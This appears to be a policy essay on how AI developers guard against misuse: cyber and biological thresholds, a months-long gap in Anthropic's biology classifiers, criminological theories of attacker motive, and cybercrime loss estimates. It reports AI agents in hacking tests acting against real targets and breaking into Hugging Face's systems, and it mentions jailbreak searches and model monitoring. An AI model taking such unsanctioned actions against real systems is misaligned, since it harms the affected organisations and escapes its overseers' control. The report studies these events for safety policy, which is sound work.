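OpenAI has published two figures that give a rough indication of its spending on safeguards. One is a system card estimate that part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra's biological and cyber safeguards used 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000. The true cost was higher because the estimate excludes the models that carried out the attacks and all human testing.

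The other figure is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That is a substantial addition, but the monitoring covers OpenAI's own training and testing and is meant to catch models that take dangerous actions without permission. The figure doesn't measure what OpenAI spends to stop criminals.

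OpenAI has given no comparable figures for fraud, so its disclosures don't show whether it spends more on everyday abuse or on biological weapons. It may well spend more on everyday abuse, since account enforcement across hundreds of millions of users takes a lot of people and computing.

### Anthropic's cyber safeguards

Most cybercriminals want money, but an attack on a power grid or a payment system could be catastrophic. Although Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, it restricted the release of its strongest model largely because of the model's cyber capabilities.

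When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 before release, it found a large jump in the model's ability to attack computer systems. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company published the evidence and held the model back from general release. It also started Project Glasswing, which gives invited organizations access to the model to secure important software. Once a wider set of blocking classifiers was ready, Anthropic released the same model to the public with those safeguards as Claude Fable 5. The Next Web reports that Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month.

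Anthropic is also moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because the individual steps of a hacking campaign can look innocent. An investigator may recognize the campaign only after seeing many requests together. Some customers pay for Anthropic to keep none of their data, so the change has a commercial cost.

These are serious measures for a harm with no threshold. The same commentary calls cyber the largest single cause of change in the August report, though its effect comes through other subjects. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, removed the models' usual safeguards and gave them internet access for a hacking challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, the models acted against real targets, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. Largely as a result, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, which does not cover a criminal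 who uses the same abilities on purpose.

Anthropic hasn't published a specific reason for leaving cyberattacks out of its thresholds. In the February report, it makes only its general case for concentrating on a few risks, and assigns its threat-intelligence researchers to track AI-assisted cyberattacks.

The reason thezvi infers, that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, is plausible but fits awkwardly with Anthropic's advice to governments. In its policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) argues that cyberattacks should be a priority because the potential harm is severe, hard to reverse and plausibly within reach of AI systems soon. The proposal would require large developers to publish an assessment of each priority risk at least every six months. To comply, Anthropic would have to add a chapter on cyberattacks to its current Risk Reports.

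The omission may matter less in law than in the policy, because Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for statutory duties and California's definition of catastrophic risk includes some cyberattacks. It may also have made little difference to Mythos 5, since Anthropic restricted the model anyway. thezvi no longer reads such policies literally. He expects a leading developer to act if a model is obviously dangerous but crosses no threshold, and to rewrite a threshold if a harmless model crosses it. If he is right, the main loss is predictability, because people outside Anthropic had no way to know beforehand what level of hacking ability would keep a model from the public, and nobody can say what the level will be next time.

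### OpenAI and the Astra decision

OpenAI did define its Critical level for cybersecurity in advance. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow the model's development until it had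 suitable safeguards, as its framework required.

A separate event makes it harder to say how much of the delay came from the threshold. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until a week later, according to Fortune (2026), and it then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on August 28.

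On September 1, OpenAI made its final decision, concluding that Astra met the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Experts had tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. Results from Irregular, an outside laboratory, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 hardest-style challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but broke into none of the fully hardened targets. OpenAI still applied the stricter level.

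Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to the public. It gave the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first and planned to give other vetted defenders access later. OpenAI makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky.

The process took 27 days from the first announcement. OpenAI never stopped all work on the model, because projects that met the new requirements could continue. Whether it kept its promise to halt development at the Critical level depends on whether the controls it announced on August 7 already counted as adequate safeguards. OpenAI judged that itself, and also judged for itself that Astra was safe enough to release.

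Both companies ended up giving the public a version with tighter filters and keeping the strongest hacking abilities for selected users. OpenAI's threshold added a public sequence of steps that outsiders could compare with a written rule. It also seems to have affected development, not just release, whereas Anthropic was not slowing development broadly when it published its August report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The threshold can't be credited with all of that difference, because there is only one case at each company and a break-in at Hugging Face pushed OpenAI in the same direction.

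A cyber threshold also doesn't guarantee much protection against ordinary cybercrime. OpenAI planned Astra's safeguards around three catastrophes: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. Thieves could well carry out the last of these, but only exceptionally ambitious ones. Anthropic's threat investigators think that people pay too much attention to AI that writes new exploits, and that the greater risk is AI that helps attackers through every stage of an operation, so that they can work faster and hit more targets with fewer resources. A gang that uses well-known methods to extort small businesses could benefit a great deal from this help without coming near the Critical level.

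OpenAI's cyber filters will still stop some of these gangs, because its ban on harmful hacking help applies well below that level. The filters offer less protection against fraud. An extortionist who asks for malicious code may trigger safeguards that OpenAI built to prevent catastrophes, but a romance scammer who asks for an affectionate letter probably won't.

### Eleven months without biological filters

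Anthropic's framework has always formally covered biological weapons, and they are among the harms for which the company has built the most safeguards. Even so, from May 2025 until April 2026, its blocking classifiers for biology didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. This gap led Anthropic to correct its February risk rating. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and exchanged roughly 133 million messages and replies with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no means of screening out even a relatively unskilled attacker. Anthropic believes such an attacker could probably have got a job testing the models for weaknesses.

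A software setting meant only for internal use caused the gap. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody reviewing flagged traffic could notice the problem. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published while the gap was still open, hadn't considered these platforms as a source of risk.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models search the saved conversations and mark those that were high risk. It marked 1,197, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short and making a weapon would take sustained help.

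This is fairly reassuring about what happened, although it depends on an automated search that could have missed something. The volume of use alone wouldn't have ruled out sustained help, since each person averaged about 2,700 exchanges. But Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that its safeguards have similar problems it doesn't know about. In a related failure on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks without biological blocking.

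So even a harm with a threshold, dedicated classifiers and the chief executive's attention can go unguarded in a place nobody thought to check. Fraud safeguards could have similar gaps, but the public would be less likely to hear about them. Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to describe noteworthy lapses in the safeguards they cover. The reports cover only the risks in the framework, so the policy would not have required Anthropic to tell anyone if a fraud filter had failed for eleven months.

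## Who do the frameworks expect to attack, and what does criminology say about motives?

Most developers that build safeguards against misuse describe the people they are trying to stop by what those people know and can afford, and write much less about what they want. Criminologists and economists have studied motive for decades, mainly through ordinary crimes such as burglary. Their findings can help estimate the share of potential attackers who try, which developers' tests don't measure.

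### Attackers by skill and resources

Anthropic sets its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons by what a model could do for people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. For novel weapons, it considers well-resourced teams that lack one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. For automated research, it also considers users backed by powerful states and malicious insiders, up to a company's chief executive.

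OpenAI refers to novices in its High threshold for biology and to experts in its Critical threshold. In its regulatory document, OpenAI bases the middle tier for cyberattacks on the help a model gives to "small organizations". Google bases its CBRN threshold on "low to medium resourced actors". It reasons that these actors are unlikely to be able to steal a model's weights, so the attacker's profile also affects how much security Google recommends.

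Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced its 2025 framework, which listed fraud as a catastrophe. The new framework covers attackers ranging from small cells with low or moderate skill to groups with extensive resources, whether or not they work for a state.

The frameworks focus most on beginners. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the industry's consensus threshold for biology concerns help to non-experts. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds a similar emphasis in cybersecurity. Amazon is a partial exception because its threshold concerns a moderately skilled attacker. Developers generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded hacking groups, although these groups may be able to do the most harm.

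The Forum suggests that such groups may gain less from AI at first and may care more about international norms. The second suggestion, which concerns motive, looks doubtful for some states. North Korean state hackers, for example, have robbed banks and cryptocurrency exchanges for years.

Developers have a good reason to classify attackers by skill, because they can test it. A laboratory can recruit biology graduates and measure how much a model helps them, but it can't recruit people who intend to commit mass murder. Skill is also what a model gives an attacker. Even so, skill may be becoming a less useful measure of danger. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned and found that technical skill no longer separated low-risk attackers from high-risk ones. How well an attacker organized AI to carry out an operation was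 a better indicator of risk.

### Where motive appears

OpenAI comes closest to naming motives in an appendix on safeguards, where its examples of malicious users are professional hackers and terrorists. The same appendix lists three claims a developer could make to show that its safeguards are good enough. One of them, "trust-based access", is that the people who get access won't use it to cause severe harm. OpenAI would support this claim about intent with identity checks and established customer relationships.

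Anthropic requires that the well-resourced teams it considers be realistic, which implies some view of who wants such weapons. It also suggests that companies bound by a credible safety regime needn't be treated as threats to each other's model weights, so it considers willingness to attack as well as ability.

| Developer | How it describes attackers | Where motive comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds; well-resourced teams; state-backed users and insiders | Teams must be realistic |
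| OpenAI | Novices and experts; small organizations | Hackers and terrorists as examples; trust in vetted users |
| Google | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Evidence on how likely people are to attempt misuse |
| Meta | Low-, moderate- and high-skilled; state and non-state | Ransom, fraud, extortion and scams |

The Forum recommends that developers state which intentions their threat models cover. Anthropic's investigators already do something similar in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which distinguishes suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and politically motivated individuals. Investigators can see what a person has been trying to do, but people writing a threshold are describing someone who may not exist yet.

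### Three theories of who offends

The economist Gary Becker gave the best-known account of crime as a choice in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He argued that some people become criminals "not because their basic motivation differs from that of other persons", but because their benefits and costs differ. In his model, the value of a crime to the person considering it is:

expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

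Here *p* is the chance of conviction, *Y* is the gain from the crime, *f* is the cost of the punishment in money, and *U* is how much the person values each result. For someone who values every dollar equally, the formula simplifies to Y − pf.

Suppose a fraud would bring in $10,000 and carry a 2% chance of conviction, and the offender would pay $200,000 to avoid being convicted. The fraud is worth $10,000 − (2% × $200,000) = $6,000 to him. If he could earn $5,000 from honest work in the same time, he chooses the fraud. If the chance of conviction rises to 4%, the fraud is worth only $2,000 and he chooses the work. An AI model could make fraud more attractive to him again by finding him more victims, hiding his identity or halving the time he needs.

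Chalfin and McCrary's research review, *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), found considerable evidence that crime falls when there are more police or better lawful jobs, but far less evidence that it falls when sentences get harsher. In theory, by contrast, doubling the punishment would deter an offender exactly as much as doubling the chance of conviction.

Becker counted satisfaction as part of *Y*, the offender's gain, so his model can in principle cover revenge or ideology as well as theft. But if the only evidence of that satisfaction is the crime itself, the model will fit any crime and predict very little. It is most useful for crimes committed for profit, where analysts can measure the gain independently.

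Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke accepted that offenders choose crime, but not that they calculate carefully. In *The Reasoning Criminal* (1986), they described offenders who pursue some benefit with limited time, information and ability. They separated the decision to get involved in crime from the decision to commit a particular act, and argued that each type of crime needs its own analysis. Wright and Decker's interviews with 105 active burglars in St. Louis, published as *Burglars on the Job* (1994), fit this account well. The burglars chose houses with some care, but many wanted quick cash to keep partying and deliberately avoided thinking about arrest.

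Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson focused more on opportunity and took the offender's motivation as given. Their routine activity theory, from *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979), holds that a predatory crime requires a motivated offender and a suitable target to meet where no capable guardian is present. They used it to explain why American crime rose in the 1960s while many social conditions were improving. More people spent the day away from home, leaving their houses empty, and valuable goods such as televisions became easier to carry.

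In their data for 1947 to 1974, crime rose along with a measure of how much time households spent away from home. That is weak evidence on its own, because many other things changed over those years. But Pratt, Holtfreter and Reisig found a similar pattern online in *Routine Online Activity and Internet Fraud Targeting* (2010). Among 922 adults surveyed in Florida, those who spent more time online and bought things from websites were more likely to be targets of internet fraud.

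Researchers developed all three theories mainly by studying common crimes, for which they could count thousands of offenses. Nobody can test the theories nearly as well on people who want to start a pandemic.

### When one route is closed

A safeguard can move crime instead of preventing it if offenders find another way. Criminologists call this displacement, and they have found less of it than many people expect. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder, such as better locks or street lighting. They found displacement in 26% of 574 comparisons and the opposite, a fall in crime that spread beyond the protected place or target, in 27%. Where crime did move, the increase elsewhere was usually smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

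Those figures probably understate how common displacement would be with AI. A burglar who gives up on one street has to learn another, while a scammer whose account is closed may be able to switch to a rival model in minutes. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier and colleagues studied services that knock websites offline for a fee. When police closed many of these services at once, attacks fell for some weeks and then recovered.

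Cornish and Clarke's *Understanding Crime Displacement* (1987) suggests that an offender will switch to another crime if it offers similar rewards and demands similar skills, effort and risk. Motive therefore matters, and airline hijackings provide a rare direct test of this. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (2005), Dugan, LaFree and Piquero analyzed 1,101 attempts, including escapes to Cuba and extortion as well as terrorism. The security measures they examined, such as metal detectors, significantly reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but not by terrorists.

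Enders and Sandler's *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993) did find fewer hijackings by international terrorists after airports installed metal detectors. But terrorists turned to other ways of taking hostages, and when governments fortified embassies, assassinations of officials increased elsewhere. Both studies suggest that politically committed attackers are harder to turn away than opportunists, though they disagree about whether terrorist hijackings fell.

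### What different attackers want

People who want money fit Becker's model best. They repeat a crime only if it makes money, and they have no reason to do more damage than they can profit from. A small increase in their costs can make many schemes unprofitable, but any decrease attracts new offenders just as readily.

**Espionage** depends on secrecy. A spy who causes a disaster loses access and may provoke retaliation, so mass death would normally ruin the operation. But spies often have the access a saboteur would need, and their government could switch from spying to sabotage much faster than an outsider could break in. In 2024, American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had gained access to infrastructure networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis.

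Ideological attackers usually want to change what other people do. The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins argued in 1975 that terrorists wanted a lot of people watching rather than a lot of people dead. Groups that depend on supporters, territory or negotiations still have reasons to limit the killing, but those reasons are much weaker for a group that believes God has ordered it or that the world is about to end.

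**Grievance** tends to be directed at a particular person or institution, such as an employer, a school or a former partner. The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (2018) found that the most common primary grievance among 63 attackers was something a person or employer had done to them. A contagious disease would suit such an attacker badly because he couldn't confine it to his target, although some people extend their grievance to a whole group or to everyone.

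Someone who wants to **kill indiscriminately** sees the deaths as the benefit of an attack. If he also expects to die, the threat of punishment will do little or nothing to deter him. A low chance of success, too much effort, or someone noticing what he is doing can still stop him. A model that makes success more likely therefore removes one of the few things holding him back. Safeguards may also do some good even if he switches methods, since most alternatives would kill far fewer people.

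### Why mass death rarely pays, and when it might

A criminal who wants money generally needs living victims who can pay. Suppose a gang has a 30% chance of getting a $1 million ransom and a 1% chance of being convicted, and would pay $5 million to avoid conviction. The attack is worth $300,000 − $50,000 = $250,000 to the gang. If the attack also killed hundreds of people, the ransom would be no larger, but police around the world would hunt for the gang. If the chance of conviction were then 20%, and the gang would pay $20 million to avoid it, the gang would expect to lose $3.7 million.

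Real gangs seem to understand this. In 2021, an attack by the ransomware group DarkSide led Colonial Pipeline to shut the line that carried much of the US East Coast's fuel. DarkSide said it wanted only to make money, not to cause problems for society. Within days, it told its partners it was closing.

Extortionists are an exception, because they can profit from threatening mass death as long as people believe them. Starting in 1984, a group in Japan tried to extort money from food companies and placed poisoned sweets in shops, labelled as poisonous. Nobody died from the sweets, and the threat was worth more to the group than a massacre would have been. But extortionists who need to prove they have a weapon must first get one, and they might then release it by accident or to show they are serious.

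Other criminals are indifferent to deaths they don't intend. Hospitals are attractive ransomware targets because they can't wait long to get their systems back. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Some attackers have limits. In 2020, a gang that had apparently meant to attack a university in Düsseldorf locked the systems of the university's hospital instead, and handed over the key when police explained the mistake.

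Criminals can also profit from mass murder when the money comes from someone other than the victims. In 2017, a man bombed the Borussia Dortmund football team's bus after betting that the club's share price would fall. A skilled criminal could also sell a weapon to a state or terrorist group that would carry out the attack itself. These schemes are unusual, but they mean a financial motive doesn't completely rule out mass-casualty attacks.

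### Do skill and the wish to kill coincide?

Many people believe that those who are able to kill on a mass scale rarely want to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and adds that AI could remove this protection by giving the ability to people who have only the motive.

Studies of terrorists seem at first to contradict the first half of the argument. *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (Krueger and Maleckova, 2003) found that Hezbollah militants were more likely than the general population to have at least a secondary education. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), Gambetta and Hertog found far more engineers among violent Islamists than they expected. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei accepting that many terrorists are fairly well educated.

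These findings are weaker evidence than they look, partly because terrorist groups choose among their volunteers and prefer capable ones. Bueno de Mesquita pointed out in *The Quality of Terror* (2005) that the people these groups use may therefore be better educated than the people who want to join. Skilled people are also overrepresented in plots that need skill, because unskilled plotters fail early or never start. An engineering degree doesn't make someone able to produce a biological weapon, and most people who join a militant group want something other than indiscriminate death. But a group can have both technical skill and the desire to kill indiscriminately, as Aum Shinrikyo did. The Japanese cult's trained scientists made the sarin it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

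Even if skill and intent were unrelated, few people would have both, because each is rare. Suppose there are 10 million novices with basic technical backgrounds and 30,000 specialists, and one in a million of each group would try to commit a mass killing in a given year. Ten novices would then try each year, but only one specialist would try every 33 years.

Suppose that a specialist who tries has a 1 in 10 chance of success and a novice has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Together, the two groups would succeed about once in 250 years. If a model raised the novice's chance to 1 in 100, they would succeed about once in ten years, 26 times as often, even if no one became more willing to kill.

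If specialists were ten times less likely than novices to want mass death, the original risk would be lower, but the same model would multiply it by 77. So if Amodei is right that skilled people are unusually unlikely to have the motive, a model that supplies the skill removes a larger share of the existing protection. All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much a model can raise a novice's chance of success.

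RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* concludes that models can already guide motivated users toward developing biological weapons. Users would still have to make the weapon, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* notes that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. In cybersecurity, an attacker may need little more than a computer, so a model like Astra can provide more of what the attacker lacks.

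An attacker also needs patience, secrecy and the ability to recover from setbacks. Axios quotes Amodei describing most individual bad actors as disturbed people who behave unpredictably and irrationally, and he thinks the unskilled ones might gain most from AI. That instability would make it harder for them to finish months of demanding work. An AI agent that could plan the work and correct mistakes would also replace some of the patience needed, but it couldn't easily stop its user from telling others about the plan.

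Some state weapons programs already have both skill and intent. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Andrew Weber, who reviewed Anthropic's September report on misuse before its release, described its biological cases as involving state-sponsored weapons developers. AI could make such programs faster or more capable. But governments generally want weapons for deterrence or war, so we can infer little from their interest about how many lone individuals want to kill at random.

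### Can easier means create intent?

The example above held the number of people who try constant, but research on access to means suggests that this number can change. Some of the clearest evidence comes from suicide prevention. In *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (1988), Clarke and Mayhew studied England and Wales as suppliers removed poisonous carbon monoxide from household gas. Gas accounted for more than 40% of suicides in 1963 and almost none by 1975. Over the same period, total suicides fell by about 35%, from 5,714 to 3,693, so most people who would have used gas apparently did not switch to another method.

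This suggests that whether someone intends to do something terrible can depend on how easy the act is. However, a suicidal crisis may pass within hours, while making a weapon takes sustained effort. Someone who keeps working at it for months has had many chances to change his mind.

Evidence on guns concerns violence against others but is harder to interpret. Reeping and colleagues found in *State Gun Laws, Gun Ownership, and Mass Shootings in the US* (2019) that states with 10% higher gun ownership had a 35% higher rate of mass shootings. They counted only shootings that killed at least four people, so the difference could come from more attempts, deadlier attempts or both. States with more guns also differ in other ways that could affect the rate.

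Berkowitz and LePage (1967) had a partner give students electric shocks and then let the students retaliate. Angry students gave more shocks when guns were lying nearby. Benjamin, Kepes and Bushman (2018) pooled 78 studies of this "weapons effect" and found that seeing weapons increased aggression on average. Giving a few extra shocks in a laboratory is very different from planning a massacre, so the experiments only make it plausible that having the means to do harm can affect a person's intentions.

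The hijacking study is closer to the case of a new weapon. Dugan and colleagues found that hijacking attempts increased after a cluster of successes, but not after a cluster of failures. The successes may have given some people the idea and convinced others who already had it that it would work. If AI enabled one widely publicized attack, the number of imitators might similarly grow.

New means can also create motives that made no practical sense before. Amodei, again quoted by Axios, worries that advances in biology may make it possible to target people of a particular ancestry with biological weapons. Someone who hates one group but doesn't want to kill everyone would have little use for an ordinary pandemic. He might want a weapon that he believed would spare his own side.

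We can't tell from this research how many people would attempt a mass killing if it became easy, but the research counts against assuming that the number is fixed. People who considered such an attack and gave up because it was too difficult mostly leave no trace in police files, so past attempts could be a poor guide to how many people would try if it were easier.

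## How much harm does financially motivated cybercrime do, and what limits it?

People who commit crimes for money leave much more evidence than people who consider a mass killing and give up. Victims complain, banks record the payments, and investigators can trace a good deal of cryptocurrency. But estimates of the damage differ by a factor of ten or more, largely because they measure different things.

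### The official figures

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints of online crime to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before. Victims lost $8.6 billion to fake investments, mostly in cryptocurrency. They lost another $3.0 billion to business email compromise, in which a criminal typically takes over or imitates a work account to redirect a payment, and $2.1 billion to fake technical support. Fraud made up 85% of all reported losses.

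Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in the UK in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which collects data from banks and card companies. The £1.28 billion includes money that banks later recovered. The report counts 4.06 million cases, but each case is one card or account, so the same person can appear several times. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* splits the losses into £703 million in payments the account holder never authorized and £576 million that victims were tricked into sending.

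Payment companies in the European Economic Area reported €4.2 billion of fraud in 2024, up from €3.5 billion, according to the European Banking Authority (2025). That was about 0.002% of the value of all payments. Losses kept rising in at least one member country, Ireland, where payment fraud increased by 27% to €179 million in 2025 (Central Bank of Ireland, 2026).

Ransomware payments are counted separately. American financial institutions reported $1.1 billion of them in 2023 and less in 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026). Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that payments worldwide fell by 8% in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* adds that the 2025 total may still reach $900 million as researchers identify more payments.

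The FBI puts ransomware losses at only $32 million, but that figure normally leaves out lost business and repairs. It also omits losses that some victims don't state and attacks that companies report directly to an FBI field office.

The best-known figures on motive come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 breaches, meaning incidents in which an unauthorized party is confirmed to have obtained data. Attackers wanted money in 88% of cases and secrets in 13%, according to *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary by the security company Positive Technologies. These figures overlap because an attacker can have more than one motive. The financial share was 99% in healthcare and 78% in education.

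These percentages probably understate espionage, because spies try to avoid detection, whereas extortionists have to make themselves known to their victims. They are also shares of breaches rather than of damage, so we can't use them to work out how much of the harm comes from people who want money.

### Harms that don't appear as money

The FBI has linked at least 20 suicides to financial sextortion of minors between October 2021 and March 2023. In financial sextortion, a criminal demands money and threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. The evidence in individual cases can be strong, because investigators often have the threats and can see when they arrived. The count is a minimum, since families and police may never discover the extortion in some cases.

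Sextortion of young people would rank near the bottom of a list of crimes by financial loss. In 2025, people under 20 made 11,316 sextortion complaints to the FBI, with losses of $1.3 million, about $115 per complaint.

McGlave and colleagues used statistics to estimate how many Medicare patients ransomware has killed. They found that in-hospital deaths rose from about 3 in 100 patients to about 4 in 100 during an attack. This is reasonable evidence that attacks kill people, but the exact number is uncertain because the study covers relatively few attacks, and the data don't show which patients would have lived without one.

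Individual cases are harder to prove. After the 2020 attack in Düsseldorf, an ambulance had to take a patient to another city, and the patient died. Prosecutors couldn't establish that the delay caused the death. In 2025, a London hospital trust said several factors had contributed to a patient's death, including a long wait for a blood test caused by an attack on its laboratory provider.

**Distress.** In a survey by ONS, the UK's national statistics office, victims of ordinary fraud reported an emotional effect in 71% of incidents in the year to March 2025, most often annoyance. The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* (Cornwell and Watkins, 2026) estimates the cost of more serious effects (fear, anxiety and depression) among individual victims in England and Wales at £1.9 billion a year, compared with £3.2 billion in direct losses. The estimate depends on some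 debatable inputs, such as valuing a year of full health at £70,000.

The FBI says that organized criminals in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams and force trafficking victims to do the work. In 2023, the UN's human rights office estimated that around 120,000 people were being held in scam operations in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia. These estimates are rough because investigators can barely enter the places involved, but even a tenth as many victims would be a grave harm, and fraud totals don't include it.

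### Why the totals disagree

Most victims don't report fraud. In the year to June 2026, people in England and Wales experienced about 4.5 million frauds, according to the ONS crime survey, but the national reporting service received 348,944 reports directly. Cornwell and Watkins cite an estimate that victims report 14% of frauds.

One way to correct for underreporting is to multiply the reported losses. The Consumer Federation of America estimated that Americans lost $148 billion to online crime in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's total, which amounts to assuming that victims report 14% of the money they lose.

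But the share of frauds that people report may be very different from the share of lost money that they report. Suppose 99 people lose $100 each and one loses $100,000. If 13 of the 99 and the person with the large loss report the crime, the police hear about 14% of the frauds but 92% of the money. Multiplying the reported losses by seven, because about one fraud in seven is reported, would then give more than six times the true total. The same method could understate the total if people who lose their savings in romance scams are too ashamed to tell anyone.

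Surveys avoid the reporting problem, but a few extreme answers can dominate their results. *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, showed how this happens. If researchers survey 1,000 people to represent 200 million adults, each answer stands for 200,000 people, so one person who falsely claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Errors in the other direction can't cancel this out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. In one American identity theft survey the paper cites, two discarded answers would have added $37 billion, more than all the other answers combined.

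Fraud losses are spread unevenly across victims, and a well-designed survey can only limit the errors this causes. ONS found that 70% of victims who lost money lost less than £250, and another 19% lost less than £1,000. Cornwell and Watkins estimate the average loss at £1,008, using the previous year's survey. If losses were distributed similarly in both years, the 11% of victims with the largest losses accounted for at least 64% of the money lost. Cornwell and Watkins had to assume a typical loss for everyone who lost more than £40,000, and they chose £60,000.

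Estimates differ most because researchers count different things as costs. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), Ross Anderson and colleagues separated criminals' earnings, victims' direct losses, indirect losses such as lower trust in online banking, and spending on defense. An estimate of the cost of spam could reasonably use either earnings or defense spending. In 2010, one network of hijacked computers sent about a third of the world's spam and earned its owners around $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on stopping spam.

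Anderson and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). They found that about half of all property crime, by both volume and value, had moved online. Payment fraud had roughly doubled, but total payments had grown faster. In both papers they argued for spending less on anticipating cybercrime and more on catching criminals.

The British figures show the same gap. Cornwell and Watkins estimate the full cost of fraud against people and businesses in England and Wales at £14.4 billion for the year to March 2024. That includes £5.0 billion for prevention and £1.4 billion for the response by police, courts and banks.

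When an AI developer is deciding whether to build a fraud safeguard, the relevant figure is usually the harm the safeguard would avert, mainly victims' losses and distress, rather than the full cost of fraud. The full cost includes banks' fraud departments, and banks would keep most of those even if one company's model became useless to scammers.

### How a fraudster makes money

The threat of punishment probably doesn't restrain most fraudsters much, and ordinary business costs restrain them more. The Police Foundation cites 3,641 fraud cases that led to a charge in a year with about 4.1 million frauds, or one for every 1,100 (though a single case can cover many frauds).

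A typical scammer sends many messages, spends time on the people who reply, persuades some of them to pay, and then has to turn the payments into money he can safely spend. His profit is:

profit = messages × [reply rate × (share who pay × payment × share he keeps − cost per reply) − cost per message]

The response rate to spam can be extremely low. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Chris Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a spam network and tracked almost 350 million messages advertising an online pharmacy. Only 28 people tried to buy anything, about one for every 12 million messages. The spammers could tolerate such a low rate because each message cost them almost nothing.

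Cashing out is often harder than finding victims. Florêncio and Herley argued in *Is Everything We Know About Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012) that criminals had far more stolen bank passwords than they could use. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief needs a "money mule", someone who receives the stolen money and sends it on irreversibly. The supply of mules therefore limits the thefts.

Banks and police still recover a lot of money at this stage. The FBI's recovery team handled $1.16 billion of attempted thefts in 2025 and froze 58% of that money, according to Security Point Break (2026). The team chooses cases where it can still act, so the rate for fraud in general must be far lower.

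Cryptocurrency weakens the limit because a victim who sends it can't ask a bank to reverse the payment. More than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 had some connection to cryptocurrency. Criminals laundered over $82 billion in cryptocurrency that year, according to Chainalysis data in Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of that and have grown rapidly.

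### Why most vulnerable people escape

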